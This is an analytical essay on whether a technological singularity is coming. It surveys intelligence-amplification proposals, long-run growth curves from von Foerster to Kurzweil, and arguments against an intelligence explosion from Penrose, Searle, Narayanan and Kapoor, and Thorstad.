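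Licklider kept a record of his working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of experimental results to the same scale, and then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He was also embarrassed to find that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical labour it would take. One man's diary is weak evidence, as he admitted, but it suggested that a computer could make a scientist much more productive without being clever.

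He didn't expect the partnership to last, because he thought machines would probably eventually outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking. One Air Force study estimated that machines would first do serious thinking of military value in about 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. In 1962 he took over a US defence research programme that led to commercial time-sharing, in which many people use one computer at once, and later to computer networks.

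The engineer Douglas Engelbart had the most thorough plan. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) treated a person and their tools as a single system, which he called H-LAM/T, short for a human using language, artifacts and methodology, in which he is trained. After some hesitation, he accepted Ashby's term "intelligence amplification", but he used it to mean that the whole system has amplified intelligence, not that people's native intelligence increases. He doubted that native intelligence was what held most people back.

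His main illustration is an architect working at a screen three feet across with a computer "clerk". The architect tries out shapes for a house on a steep hillside, and the clerk redraws the excavation, looks things up in catalogues and keeps the growing lists of specifications. It also works out that one window will dazzle drivers on the road above between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about the window.

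Engelbart thought that a better tool would also change how people think, and he tested this by making a tool worse. He tied a pencil to a brick, which made writing slow, large and tiring. He reasoned that a civilisation with only brick pencils would have kept fewer records, done fewer calculations and developed different ideas. The test showed only that the brick made handwriting worse, so his conclusion about civilisation is a plausible guess.

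He also proposed a human version of the self-improvement loop. He thought researchers should pursue the quickest gains first and use their increased effectiveness to achieve the next ones, so he wanted the first prototype to help with computer programming. Unlike in Good's loop, a person remains part of every round. Better tools make that person more effective, but the next round still has to wait for people to learn new methods.

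The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* presents a modern version of the tool-based approach. Its main concern is that AI will make ordinary people irrelevant, and it calls for AI that augments what people can do and for making that AI available to as many people as possible.

### Vinge's easier road

Engelbart proposed amplifying people without changing the brain, while Vinge thought that amplification could go all the way to superhuman intelligence. Vinge called this easier than building AI because AI researchers would first have to figure out what people really are and then build machines that are all of that, whereas people who improve themselves start from what evolution has already built. He saw a possible precedent in the speculation that life on Earth began as an addition to still more primitive life made of growing crystals.

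The first of those steps is the weak point. AI developers have made much progress without finding out what people are, by training large networks on what people have written. In a 2026 *FAQ* on the subject, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a leading advocate of amplification, argues that most of the skills of current AI come from copying human work in this way. If so, AI developers also saved work by using what evolution had already built, and Vinge's comparison no longer clearly favours amplification.

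Vinge wanted computer scientists to recognise that research on networks and interfaces was as profound as AI, and potentially as wild. He listed projects that would look more important from this point of view.

- Chess tournaments should admit teams of a human and a computer. Programs could already beat almost everyone, but few people had asked how a human might use that power to get something even better.
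- Designers of group software should treat a team as a "combination organism" and write rules of order for it. Members could then contribute their expertise without their egos getting in the way.
- Software that advises people on decisions should also take guidance from them, and not just hand down answers like an oracle.
- The internet was already a joint human and machine tool. He thought it was progressing fastest of all and that people vastly underestimated it.
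- Direct links to the brain could start small. Even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus, while a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million.

He suggested that a very high-bandwidth connection might have to be in place while the brain was forming. He proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains would develop with access to simulated neural structures. Most of the other items on his list are ordinary office technology by comparison, and people now use much of it without thinking of themselves as amplified.

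### More capable people before AGI

Benson-Tilsen spent about a decade researching alignment, the problem of building AI that reliably does what is good for people. He concluded that it was extremely hard and that more money and effort would hardly help at present, and he now works on reprogenetics. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, written in November 2025 under the name tsvibt, he set out why human intelligence amplification (HIA) should reduce the risk that artificial general intelligence (AGI) wipes out humanity. He uses AGI to mean a system that can learn and invent for itself well enough to improve itself and probably take over the world. He has strong amplification in mind, perhaps 30 to 50 IQ points.

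His most direct argument is that people of this kind might solve alignment. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI researchers working on alignment to medieval alchemists, who could not tell feeling close to making gold from knowing how to make it. People usually survive such mistakes, but they might not survive one with superintelligence. People a step or two beyond Einstein might notice when they were fooling themselves and be confident only when they were right. Nobody has met such a person, so this is a hope about how judgment improves with intelligence.

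Benson-Tilsen adds that good outcomes generally take more understanding than bad ones. For example, a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next, while anyone with a knife can cut a patient open. Greater intelligence should therefore help people who want AI to go well more than it helps those who only want it to be powerful. He also applies a reversal test. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would make humanity safer, and it would be an odd coincidence if today's level were exactly the best one.

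If alignment is too hard even for more intelligent people, they might find a way to avoid AGI, perhaps by working out how to keep a ban in force for a century or how to improve public decision-making. He argues in the *FAQ* that a pause in AI development needs some such purpose, because otherwise it only holds off the danger without fixing the cause.

He also thinks amplification would weaken the motive to build AGI. AGI developers promise cures and abundance, and these promises would be less persuasive if millions of human geniuses were already delivering both. He doesn't know how large this effect would be, but says it is "presumably not very large", since many developers want money, power or status. A commenter on his post *New cause area* (2026) wrote more bluntly that people are trying to build AGI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper and more controllable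 than any human genius and to arrive much sooner.

The obvious problem is time. A child born today with improved genes would need 15 or 20 years to grow up, and Benson-Tilsen accepts that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15. He replies with a calculation. Suppose that the hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in the coming year if it hasn't arrived yet, is a constant h. Suppose also that more work now would let amplified people make the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50. The work then prevents a catastrophe if AGI would have arrived in those ten years, and the probability of that is

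(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50.

At a hazard rate of 5% a year, this comes to about 5%. At 10%, which makes AGI more likely than not within seven years, it is still about 1%, which is a lot if the alternative is extinction. At 20%, it falls to about 0.01%, or one chance in 8,000. The calculation also assumes that the amplified people succeed.

Benson-Tilsen considers 10% extremely aggressive because he sees no convincing evidence that researchers have the main ideas needed for AGI. One of his reasons is that humans are still far better at coming up with good new concepts, a claim that is harder to defend after AI's contributions to long-standing mathematical problems in 2026. *If Anyone Builds It* doesn't rely on such a low probability. It argues that amplification cannot work alongside AI development, because even the cleverest researchers would need years or decades for alignment, so the AI companies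 must be shut down first. Amplifying people first would then depend on a political achievement that would itself be remarkable.

### Keeping up with AI

Elon Musk offers a different argument, which doesn't require anyone to stop AI. Olson (2026) reports in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* that Musk plans for his company Neuralink to make more brain implants so that people can keep pace with superintelligent AI that might go awry. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build superintelligence, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or something like it can augment their intelligence. Kurzweil also expects people and machines to merge, as part of a much longer trend.

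The case for a brain link starts from Engelbart's observation that a person can affect the world only through limited channels, such as speech and hand movements. A faster computer doesn't help much if its user still has to type. If AI keeps improving while people still rely on keyboards, they will fall further behind. A direct connection might remove the limit these channels impose.

But a wider channel between a person and a computer doesn't speed up the person's brain. If the software doubles in quality every few months and the person doesn't improve, the person does a shrinking share of the thinking. Licklider called such systems "humanly extended machines", in which people do only the jobs that nobody has managed to automate. To keep up fully, people would have to improve as fast as AI for as long as it keeps improving.

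A defender could answer that a small share of the thinking is enough if it is the right share. Ashby's point was that a one-bit choice can direct a much larger one, so a merged person might still set the goals while the machine does nearly all the thinking. But the argument would then be about control, which an implant doesn't provide. The secretary has to look up the plumber you chose, whereas a superintelligent partner might not reliably pursue the goals you set. If it doesn't, it is just as dangerous when connected to your brain, and arguably more so.

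### A sinister elite

Vinge hoped amplification would prove clearly safer than AI, but he ended up unsure. Amplifying individuals, he wrote, "creates a rather sinister elite". He argued that millions of years of evolution have taught people to see competition as deadly, even though losers today can copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises. He thought a mind built from scratch might be much more benign than one shaped by that evolution.

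*If Anyone Builds It* takes the opposite position, arguing that humans come "pre-aligned" because the most intelligent of them have the same basic social feelings as everyone else, whereas AI may end up with drives that nobody intended or understands. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because Vinge was imagining a mind that somebody designs, while Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about AI that companies train without understanding the result. Building Vinge's benign machine would presumably require the same solution to alignment that amplified people are supposed to find.

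Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry, but think it is manageable if the people amplified are already visibly altruistic, gain intelligence only slowly and work in a well-designed institution. Benson-Tilsen can't use this reply because he assumes, in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, his collection of arguments against his own position, that amplification will be open to everyone. He thinks choosing who deserves it would be largely unworkable and morally fraught, and believes that wide access would strengthen the decent majority that keeps dangerous minorities in check. An advocate therefore can't claim the safety benefits of both careful selection and open access.

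### Whether cleverer people would build dangerous AI sooner

More intelligent people might also make the danger worse. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, quoted in *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, argue that the growth of knowledge is already bad for humanity on the whole, because it makes threats such as cheap nuclear bombs and engineered diseases easier to create. Cognitive enhancement would speed up that growth.

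Benson-Tilsen applies the same worry to AI in detail. He doesn't believe everything on his list, but he says some of it gives him real pause. Theoretical AI research depends heavily on difficult ideas, so it would gain a lot from extra brainpower, and it is hard to regulate because it needs little more than ordinary computers. Regulation depends more on legwork and on giving politicians time to absorb the danger, and extra IQ points would help less with either. Alignment may also gain less than the rest of AI research, because its problems have to be solved more nearly in sequence and often need patience and wisdom as well as cleverness. He compares the possible result to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

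Whether amplification helps could depend on its strength. On his list, AI research in general benefits from many somewhat cleverer people, while alignment mainly needs a few extraordinary ones. Weak methods seem likely to arrive first, so the early effect could be harmful even if the later one is good.

One commenter pointed out that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. That raises the question of how good people's strategic judgment would be after a large rise in intelligence. Benson-Tilsen called it a good question and was still thinking it through, though he expected to conclude that amplification was very valuable. His best answer is that if enough people use the technology, some of them should, by chance, be wise as well as brilliant. He adds that if society steers its cleverest people into building dangerous AI, that is itself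 a hard problem that needs more brainpower. That may be true, but the people whose intelligence was amplified might not work on that problem first.

He also thinks that more intelligent leaders of AI companies would see the danger and stop, and that leaders would find it harder to ignore warnings from people who were obviously cleverer than them. This will persuade only those who already agree with him about the danger, because someone who thinks alignment is manageable would expect cleverer leaders to go ahead with more confidence.

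### Access and consent

Critics of *New cause area* raised the history of eugenics, the movement to breed supposedly better people, which led to coercion and atrocities. One wrote that a well-meaning inventor won't control the technology once it is out, and imagined Bulgarians who had adopted amplification looking down on Romanians who had banned it. Benson-Tilsen answers that eugenics let those in power decide which traits were good, whereas he wants to leave the choice to parents and forbid pressure on them. He also wants the technology to become cheap, and to develop first in a liberal democracy. These conditions are sensible, but as the critic had already pointed out, he has no way to enforce them.

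Another commenter claimed that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity, can raise children's IQ for less than a dollar a point by reducing lead poisoning. If that's true, it is far cheaper than any genetic method and helps the people who have least. Benson-Tilsen called it fantastic but said that humanity mainly needs more very, very smart people, and that the gain from removing lead can't be repeated. Someone who mainly cares about equal access would fund the charity, and he wouldn't disagree with that choice, but reducing lead poisoning doesn't produce the geniuses he thinks humanity needs.

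A child can't agree to any of this. One commenter noted that people can now blame only chance for the traits they were born with, but in future they could blame their parents, including parents who chose to change nothing while everyone else's children improved. Benson-Tilsen said he would accept that drawback for his own children, and that the same complaint would apply to any new advantage that only some parents give. The commenter suggested working in parallel on methods for adults, who can decide for themselves. Benson-Tilsen supports that research, but he points out that geneticists can compare the genes of living people, while the only way to learn how a new brain drug affects an adult's intelligence is to give it to somebody.

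## The view that long-run trends lead to the threshold

Some writers think historical trends already show that the threshold is coming. Population, economic output and computing power have grown faster and faster, and if these trends continue, growth will become extremely rapid within a few decades. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AI, brain implants or something else causes this growth, because the same trends have continued through many changes of technology.

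### Friday 13 November 2026

The most famous forecast of this kind is *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve reached infinity at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, and the paper gives the date as Friday, 13 November 2026.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity is almost a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then be better at surviving, so its growth rate would rise with its size. If the growth rate is proportional to the population N, this is the population equation from the opening section, dN/dt = cN². Dividing by N² turns it into a straight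 line:

d(1/N)/dt = −(1/N²) × dN/dt = −c

So 1/N falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, when N becomes infinite. Von Foerster and colleagues estimated the strength of the effect from the data instead of assuming strict proportionality, and found that it was almost exactly proportional.

You can check this by plotting 1/N, where N is the population, for two different years and seeing where a straight line through the two points reaches zero. The table does this with population figures from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*. For 2026 it uses the United Nations estimate of 8.3 billion, which Pielke (2026) quotes in *Doomsday Friday*.

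| Line through | Population in millions | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 and 1800 | 425 and 900 | 2068 |
| 1800 and 1900 | 900 and 1,625 | 2024 |
| 1900 and 1960 | 1,625 and 3,019 | 2030 |
| 1960 and 1990 | 3,019 and 5,333 | 2029 |
| 1990 and 2026 | 5,333 and 8,300 | 2091 |

For nearly two centuries the lines pointed to dates between 2024 and 2030. But the formula began to fail earlier than the table suggests. It required the growth rate of world population to keep rising, whereas that rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, according to David Roodman's 2020 analysis for the funding organisation Open Philanthropy.

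World population stayed close to the curve for another two decades because in 1960 it was larger than the formula's figure and growing faster. There were 3.0 billion people, compared with 2.8 billion in the formula, and the population was growing by 2% a year, compared with 1.5%. The formula's growth rate exceeded the real one from the 1970s, and its total exceeded the real total from the early 1990s. For 2020 the formula gave 26.6 billion people.

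Population growth slowed because families had fewer children as incomes rose, schooling expanded and people moved to cities. Von Foerster and colleagues had written that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady, which in 1960 meant roughly halving the birth rate. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts today's global birth rate at slightly less than half the 1960 level. Most of the world reached this lower rate without a peoplo-stat, though Pielke points out that India's forced sterilisations and China's one-child policy caused enormous suffering.

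It is unclear how seriously von Foerster and his co-authors meant the date. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who meant it as a tongue-in-cheek warning that people should curb population growth before the planet's limits did. But he and his co-authors defended the mathematics with some spirit when critics wrote to the journal calling the work "ridiculous". They also claimed only that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Read that way, the paper correctly showed that the trend had to end.

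### Kremer's explanation

Kremer, whose two assumptions appeared in the opening section, proposed an economic explanation for the curve. He argued that more people bring faster progress because an invention costs the same to make whether ten people use it or ten million.

He tested this on estimates going back to one million BC, and found that each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year. He also compared societies that had no contact with each other, and found that those with more land, and therefore more people at the start, had faster technological change. This is better evidence than the curve, because many things changed over a million years, whereas the passage of time can't explain differences between places over the same period.

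Kremer's fuller model also explains why population growth eventually slows. People can multiply only so fast. Once technology improves faster than that, income per person starts to rise, and above a certain income people choose to have fewer children. Population growth therefore slows without famine or collapse. Technology can keep accelerating for some time afterwards, since the number of potential inventors is still increasing.

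### Hanson's growth modes

After the nineteenth century, then, population is no longer a good measure of what humanity can do. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used the value of everything the world produces instead. In the version he prefers, his three modes of growth have these doubling times:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
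| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

The figure for industry looks wrong at first, because the world economy doubles only about every 15 years. Hanson attributes the difference to a change from farming to industry so gradual that it was still only half complete in 2000. A simpler version, which adds the modes together, gives industry a doubling time of 15 years, but it needs an extra mode between farming and industry that he finds hard to interpret.

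In his account, a new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy. Suppose one sector doubles every year. While it makes up a thousandth of the economy, it adds only a tenth of a percentage point to growth, so hardly anyone notices. Seven years later it is about a tenth of the economy and adds roughly ten points.

Each new growth mode has been about 150 to 240 times faster than the last. Another jump of that size would cut the economy's doubling time from 6.3 years to one to two weeks. Hanson admits that this sounds fantastic, but says that forecasts of the earlier transitions would have sounded just as fantastic at the time.

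Hanson is much less precise about when the next transition would happen. If each growth mode lasts until output has grown by as much as it did in earlier modes, the transition should have come in 1976 or 1996. A slightly different assumption gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. On 1 June 1998, in *Is a singularity just around the corner* (Hanson, 1998), he read historical trends as pointing to a transition in about a century and a half. Four days later he announced another analysis, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), which found that the transition might come within about 50 years.

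Hanson also checked what his models would have forecast from data up to 1900. The simpler version gave a 35-fold increase in world output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version gave only 22-fold, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates. But even the estimate of the next mode's growth rate is based on three earlier jumps, one of which is from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human output.

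### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil argued that evolution and technology both speed up because each stage produces the tools for the next. Each technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but by then another is ready to take over. His main evidence is the amount of computing a dollar buys, which rose throughout the twentieth century as engineers moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The Depression and two world wars caused little interruption. He calculated that there would be about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the pace of the year 2000.

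He expects AI to reach human level by 2029, a date he has kept since 1999. His test is whether judges in a typed conversation can tell the machine from a person, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass it by 2029.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used a short calculation to date the singularity to 2045. He estimated the capacity of a human brain at 10^16 calculations per second, which gives ten billion people a combined 10^26. On his curve, a thousand dollars will buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. He guessed that the world would by then be spending a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough to buy a billion times the brainpower of all humanity.

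Kurzweil chose 2045 because a billionfold increase seemed to him a profound enough change, not because the curve singles out that year. If the amount of computing per dollar doubles every year, requiring only a thousandfold increase puts the singularity twenty years earlier, in 2025. Kurzweil's calculation also counts processing power as intelligence, which Hanson had objected to in 1996.

Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines rather than be left behind by them. He thinks that in the 2030s, microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that does most abstract thinking, to external computers, and that people will then do more and more of their thinking on those computers. This would be a very strong form of intelligence amplification. Kurzweil treats it as the next stage of the trend, whereas Benson-Tilsen thinks people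 must make a deliberate effort to get there before AI does.

Kurzweil predicts double-exponential growth, meaning an exponential of an exponential, rather than a finite-time singularity. In his equations, knowledge grows in proportion to the existing stock of knowledge and to the resources devoted to computing, and those resources themselves grow exponentially. He considered a mathematical infinity unlikely and expected growth to become so fast that it would look like a break in history to anyone whose brain was still unenhanced.

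*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates and the merger, but Kurzweil's account of the route to human-level AI has changed more. In 2005 he expected much of the software to come from working out how the brain does things, while in 2024 he gave a large part of the credit to neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data. He also noted that some forecasts were now earlier than his. After AI's results in mathematics in 2026, his date of 2029 is harder to dismiss than it was in 1999. This supports his method, but it is much weaker evidence for 2045, which depends on the merger and on the same curve continuing for two more decades.

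### Testing the curves

The close fit of these curves is less impressive given the source of their early data. Kremer took most of his pre-1900 figures from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The economic historian Brad De Long then used Kremer's population figures to estimate world output, and Hanson used De Long's estimates. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) adds that another standard source, by Angus Maddison, also draws heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the years before 1500. Curves from different writers therefore agree about the distant past partly because they rely on the same atlas.

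Different choices of data also give different dates. Hanson fitted a hyperbola, the shape of von Foerster's curve, to two million years of world output, and it went to infinity in 2004. Roodman used data starting in 10,000 BC and got 2047. Even with a single method, the predicted date stays imprecise until it is close. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These errors range from about an eighth to a quarter of the time remaining.

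Kurzweil's chart of historical milestones shows the gaps between events such as the first cells, the first language and the first computers shrinking regularly towards the present, but this pattern could arise because people remember recent history in more detail. Suppose a historian picks events from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago, and so on, each half as old as the one before. The gaps halve every time, and the series converges on the day the historian made the list. A historian who picked events the same way in 1500 would have found that they converged on 1500. Kurzweil replied that he had combined fifteen lists from different sources, including Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and that they showed the same pattern. That makes it unlikely that he hand-picked the events, but all fifteen lists could share the same bias towards the recent past.

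The choice of equation also matters. Roodman built a model in which random shocks disturb the growth of world output, hoping to make infinity possible instead of inevitable. Once fitted to the data, the model gave a one in 10^69 chance that output would never explode. Ord explains that such a result is less informative than it looks, because in the usual equation growth depends on a power of the current level, and every version that outgrows an exponential also reaches infinity in finite time. Anyone who fits this equation to data and finds accelerating growth will therefore always get a singularity, and the data affect only its estimated date.

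Roodman tested his model and found that it failed in two places. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories, and it was unexpectedly high again in 1870 and 1913. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. *Hyperbolic growth* shows the same slowdown in its estimates of how long world output took to double. Starting from AD 0, the doublings took roughly 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, the next took 20 years, and the one after that has taken longer still.

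Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended, each with a new burst of innovation. He also denies that he was merely fitting curves, since his equation is a special case of models that economists already use to explain growth. These are fair points, but they support the possibility of another burst and give little evidence about whether it will come by 2047.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed this literature, doubts that there was ever a single pattern to extend. He thinks the past ten thousand years were too complex and varied for a model with one variable and a few fixed parameters. In the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman accepted that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, but he didn't think this ruled out a singularity. He argued that if Hanson's next mode doubled the economy every few days, the mode after that could also arrive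 within days and double the economy in seconds. Roodman also argued that a crude pattern can correct the overconfidence of people who know all the details. He thinks giving his model even a little weight should make people take extreme outcomes more seriously, though he doesn't treat 2047 as a forecast.

Kremer's model shows why it helps to know the mechanism behind a trend. When richer parents began having fewer children, extra output no longer led to extra inventors, which removed the cause of the acceleration. In 1960, someone who knew the mechanism could at least have watched the birth rate for signs of this change, which the curve alone gave no reason to expect.

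Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could restore the broken link between output and the number of inventors, because money might then pay for more research capacity without population growth. Economic growth could return to something like the old curve. This is probably the best case for taking the long trend seriously after its failure. But it makes the forecast depend on one technology, since growth would speed up again only when AI can do a researcher's job, and no one can predict when that will be from two thousand years of population figures.

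## The view that there will be no threshold

People who expect no threshold disagree about why. Some deny that a mind greater than human is possible. Others accept that it is possible but deny that its arrival would greatly speed up further progress. Still others deny only that the change would be abrupt, and expect people to adapt to AI over decades, as they did to electricity. You can hold any one of these views without the others. Someone who expects slow change may think very highly of AI's abilities, so a list of AI's achievements does not refute their view.

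### Whether greater minds are possible

The physicist Roger Penrose based his argument against thinking machines on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of proof rules that covers ordinary arithmetic, one can construct a true statement about whole numbers that the rules can't prove. Penrose imagined a computer program that captures everything a mathematician can establish. He argued that the mathematician could see that the program was sound, construct its Gödel statement and see that this was true too. The program can't prove that statement, so it doesn't capture everything the mathematician can establish. Penrose concluded that human understanding isn't computation, and he looked for its source in physics that nobody has worked out yet.

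Penrose's argument is weakest where it assumes that the mathematician can see that the program is sound. A program that matched a human mind might be far too complicated for anyone to check. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so a perfect copy of one would make them too, and Gödel's theorem applies only to rules that never contradict themselves. Even if Penrose is right, engineers and scientists hardly ever need the ability he says programs lack. In 2026, AI systems solved long-standing problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, though many people had taken his argument to rule out such work.

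The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that computers don't understand anything. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and by following the rules he gives answers so good that they take him for a native speaker. He still understands no Chinese, and Searle thought a computer running a program was in the same position. Some critics reply that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. This dispute hardly matters for the singularity, because Searle allowed the answers to be perfect, so his argument doesn't rule out a machine that designs better chips without understanding them.

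Vinge took both arguments seriously and asked what people would see if either were correct. He thought hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because design could not be automated. The same could happen if brains were much more powerful than they looked. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do so much computing that those computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

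Hardware did not level off on that schedule, and the number of transistors on the best chips kept growing for another two decades. Engineers now expect a slowdown, but more because of heat, cost and the size of atoms than because of a failure to automate design. AI also produced its mathematical results without anyone settling how much computing a neuron does.

A more modest doubt is about how far machines could surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible", depending on the definition. They think there are few real-world tasks at which human limits matter as much as they do in chess, where sheer computing power gives machines a decisive advantage. Their two testable predictions are that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools,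 at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had misunderstood what they mean by human ability. They don't regard it as fixed by biology, because people get better as their tools, including AI, improve. This makes their general claim hard to refute, since anyone who copies a superhuman AI's forecast will do as well as the AI. Their specific prediction about forecasting is easier to test because it includes only simple tools.

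So far the forecasting prediction has held, though not by much. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, from Alexander's own blog, Astral Codex Ten, places the average person at 0 on a rough scale, the best ordinary AI model at 20, the best specialised AI forecaster at 30 and professional human forecasters at 35. Some of these figures are guesses. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from the same blog, describes a single question about 2040. Two AI forecasters gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human expert gave 5 to 10%. One question is too few to tell who is better, and its answer won't be known for years. But one of the AI forecasts took five minutes and cost $8, and a machine that equals the experts at that speed and price is already superhuman in Vinge's weak sense.

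People have lost more ground to AI in persuasion. Import AI (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which AI was more persuasive than human experts. The experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. AI's advantage came from producing more information faster, and coached experts could match it when the experimenters limited it to human speed and message length. This looks rather like the advantage machines have in chess. The prediction still holds if read exactly as worded, because changing someone's mind about a policy, or about how much to give to charity, isn't the same as getting them to act against their own interests.

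### Whether greater minds would speed up progress

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the claim that an intelligence explosion would follow. His argument has five premises.

1. This is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find as a field advances.
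3. A single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process.
4. Resources and the laws of physics eventually limit any kind of growth.
5. Intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

He concludes that people should give the hypothesis little credence until its defenders supply much stronger evidence than they have so far.

To show how much growth the hypothesis requires, Thorstad calculates how long a thousandfold increase would take. At 2% a year it takes almost 350 years, and even doubling every two years it takes 20 years. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months.

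Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where people soon catch the easy fish and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but in the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep chips improving at the same pace rose eighteenfold. Replacing the researchers with machines doesn't make the remaining problems easier.

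Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but the growth equation already includes this, and his chip example supports the other side. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times over that period, while research effort doubled only about four times. That makes r, the returns to research effort, about 5, well above the 1 that acceleration requires. The example shows that ideas can get much harder to find without getting harder fast enough to stop the feedback loop. It doesn't prove that a chip explosion was ever possible, because people still had to build the factories, and a chip with twice the transistors doesn't do twice the research.

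Thorstad's premise about bottlenecks is stronger. If nine tenths of a process can be made faster and the rest can't, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. Improving hardware also means mining materials, building plants and generating energy, and Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. But a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one, which is about as far as Chan and colleagues take their own curve seriously. A bottleneck of this size would prevent godlike machines from emerging within months, but progress could still easily be fast enough to cause a shock.

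Growth also faces physical limits, and nobody disputes that it must stop somewhere. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. The disagreement is over how much software running on existing chips could improve before it reached its own limit. Thorstad thinks algorithms may already be near their best possible performance, but he offers little evidence beyond how long people have worked on them.

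To support his last premise, he cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each case, exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. He adds that the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

Whether a gain is linear depends on the scale, though. Chess ratings are built so that each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so the same record can look linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Thorstad invited defenders to name a plausible measure that rises exponentially, and said that nobody had. The length of the tasks that AI can complete is now such a measure, since it keeps doubling within months. He could reply that computing power has also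 been growing exponentially, and that task length isn't intelligence. Both points are reasonable, but part of his case was that nobody had named such a measure.

Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes the positive arguments. To support the claim that design ability keeps pace with intelligence, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers argued that Turing wasn't very different but helped to design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the earliest days of the field, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

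Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Bostrom, who expects an explosion if people and machines put a lot of effort into improving AI while improvement remains easy. One of Bostrom's examples is the first emulation of a human brain, which programmers could probably simplify and speed up soon after it first ran. Thorstad accepts that the early gains might be quick but sees no reason to think they would continue, and Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns.

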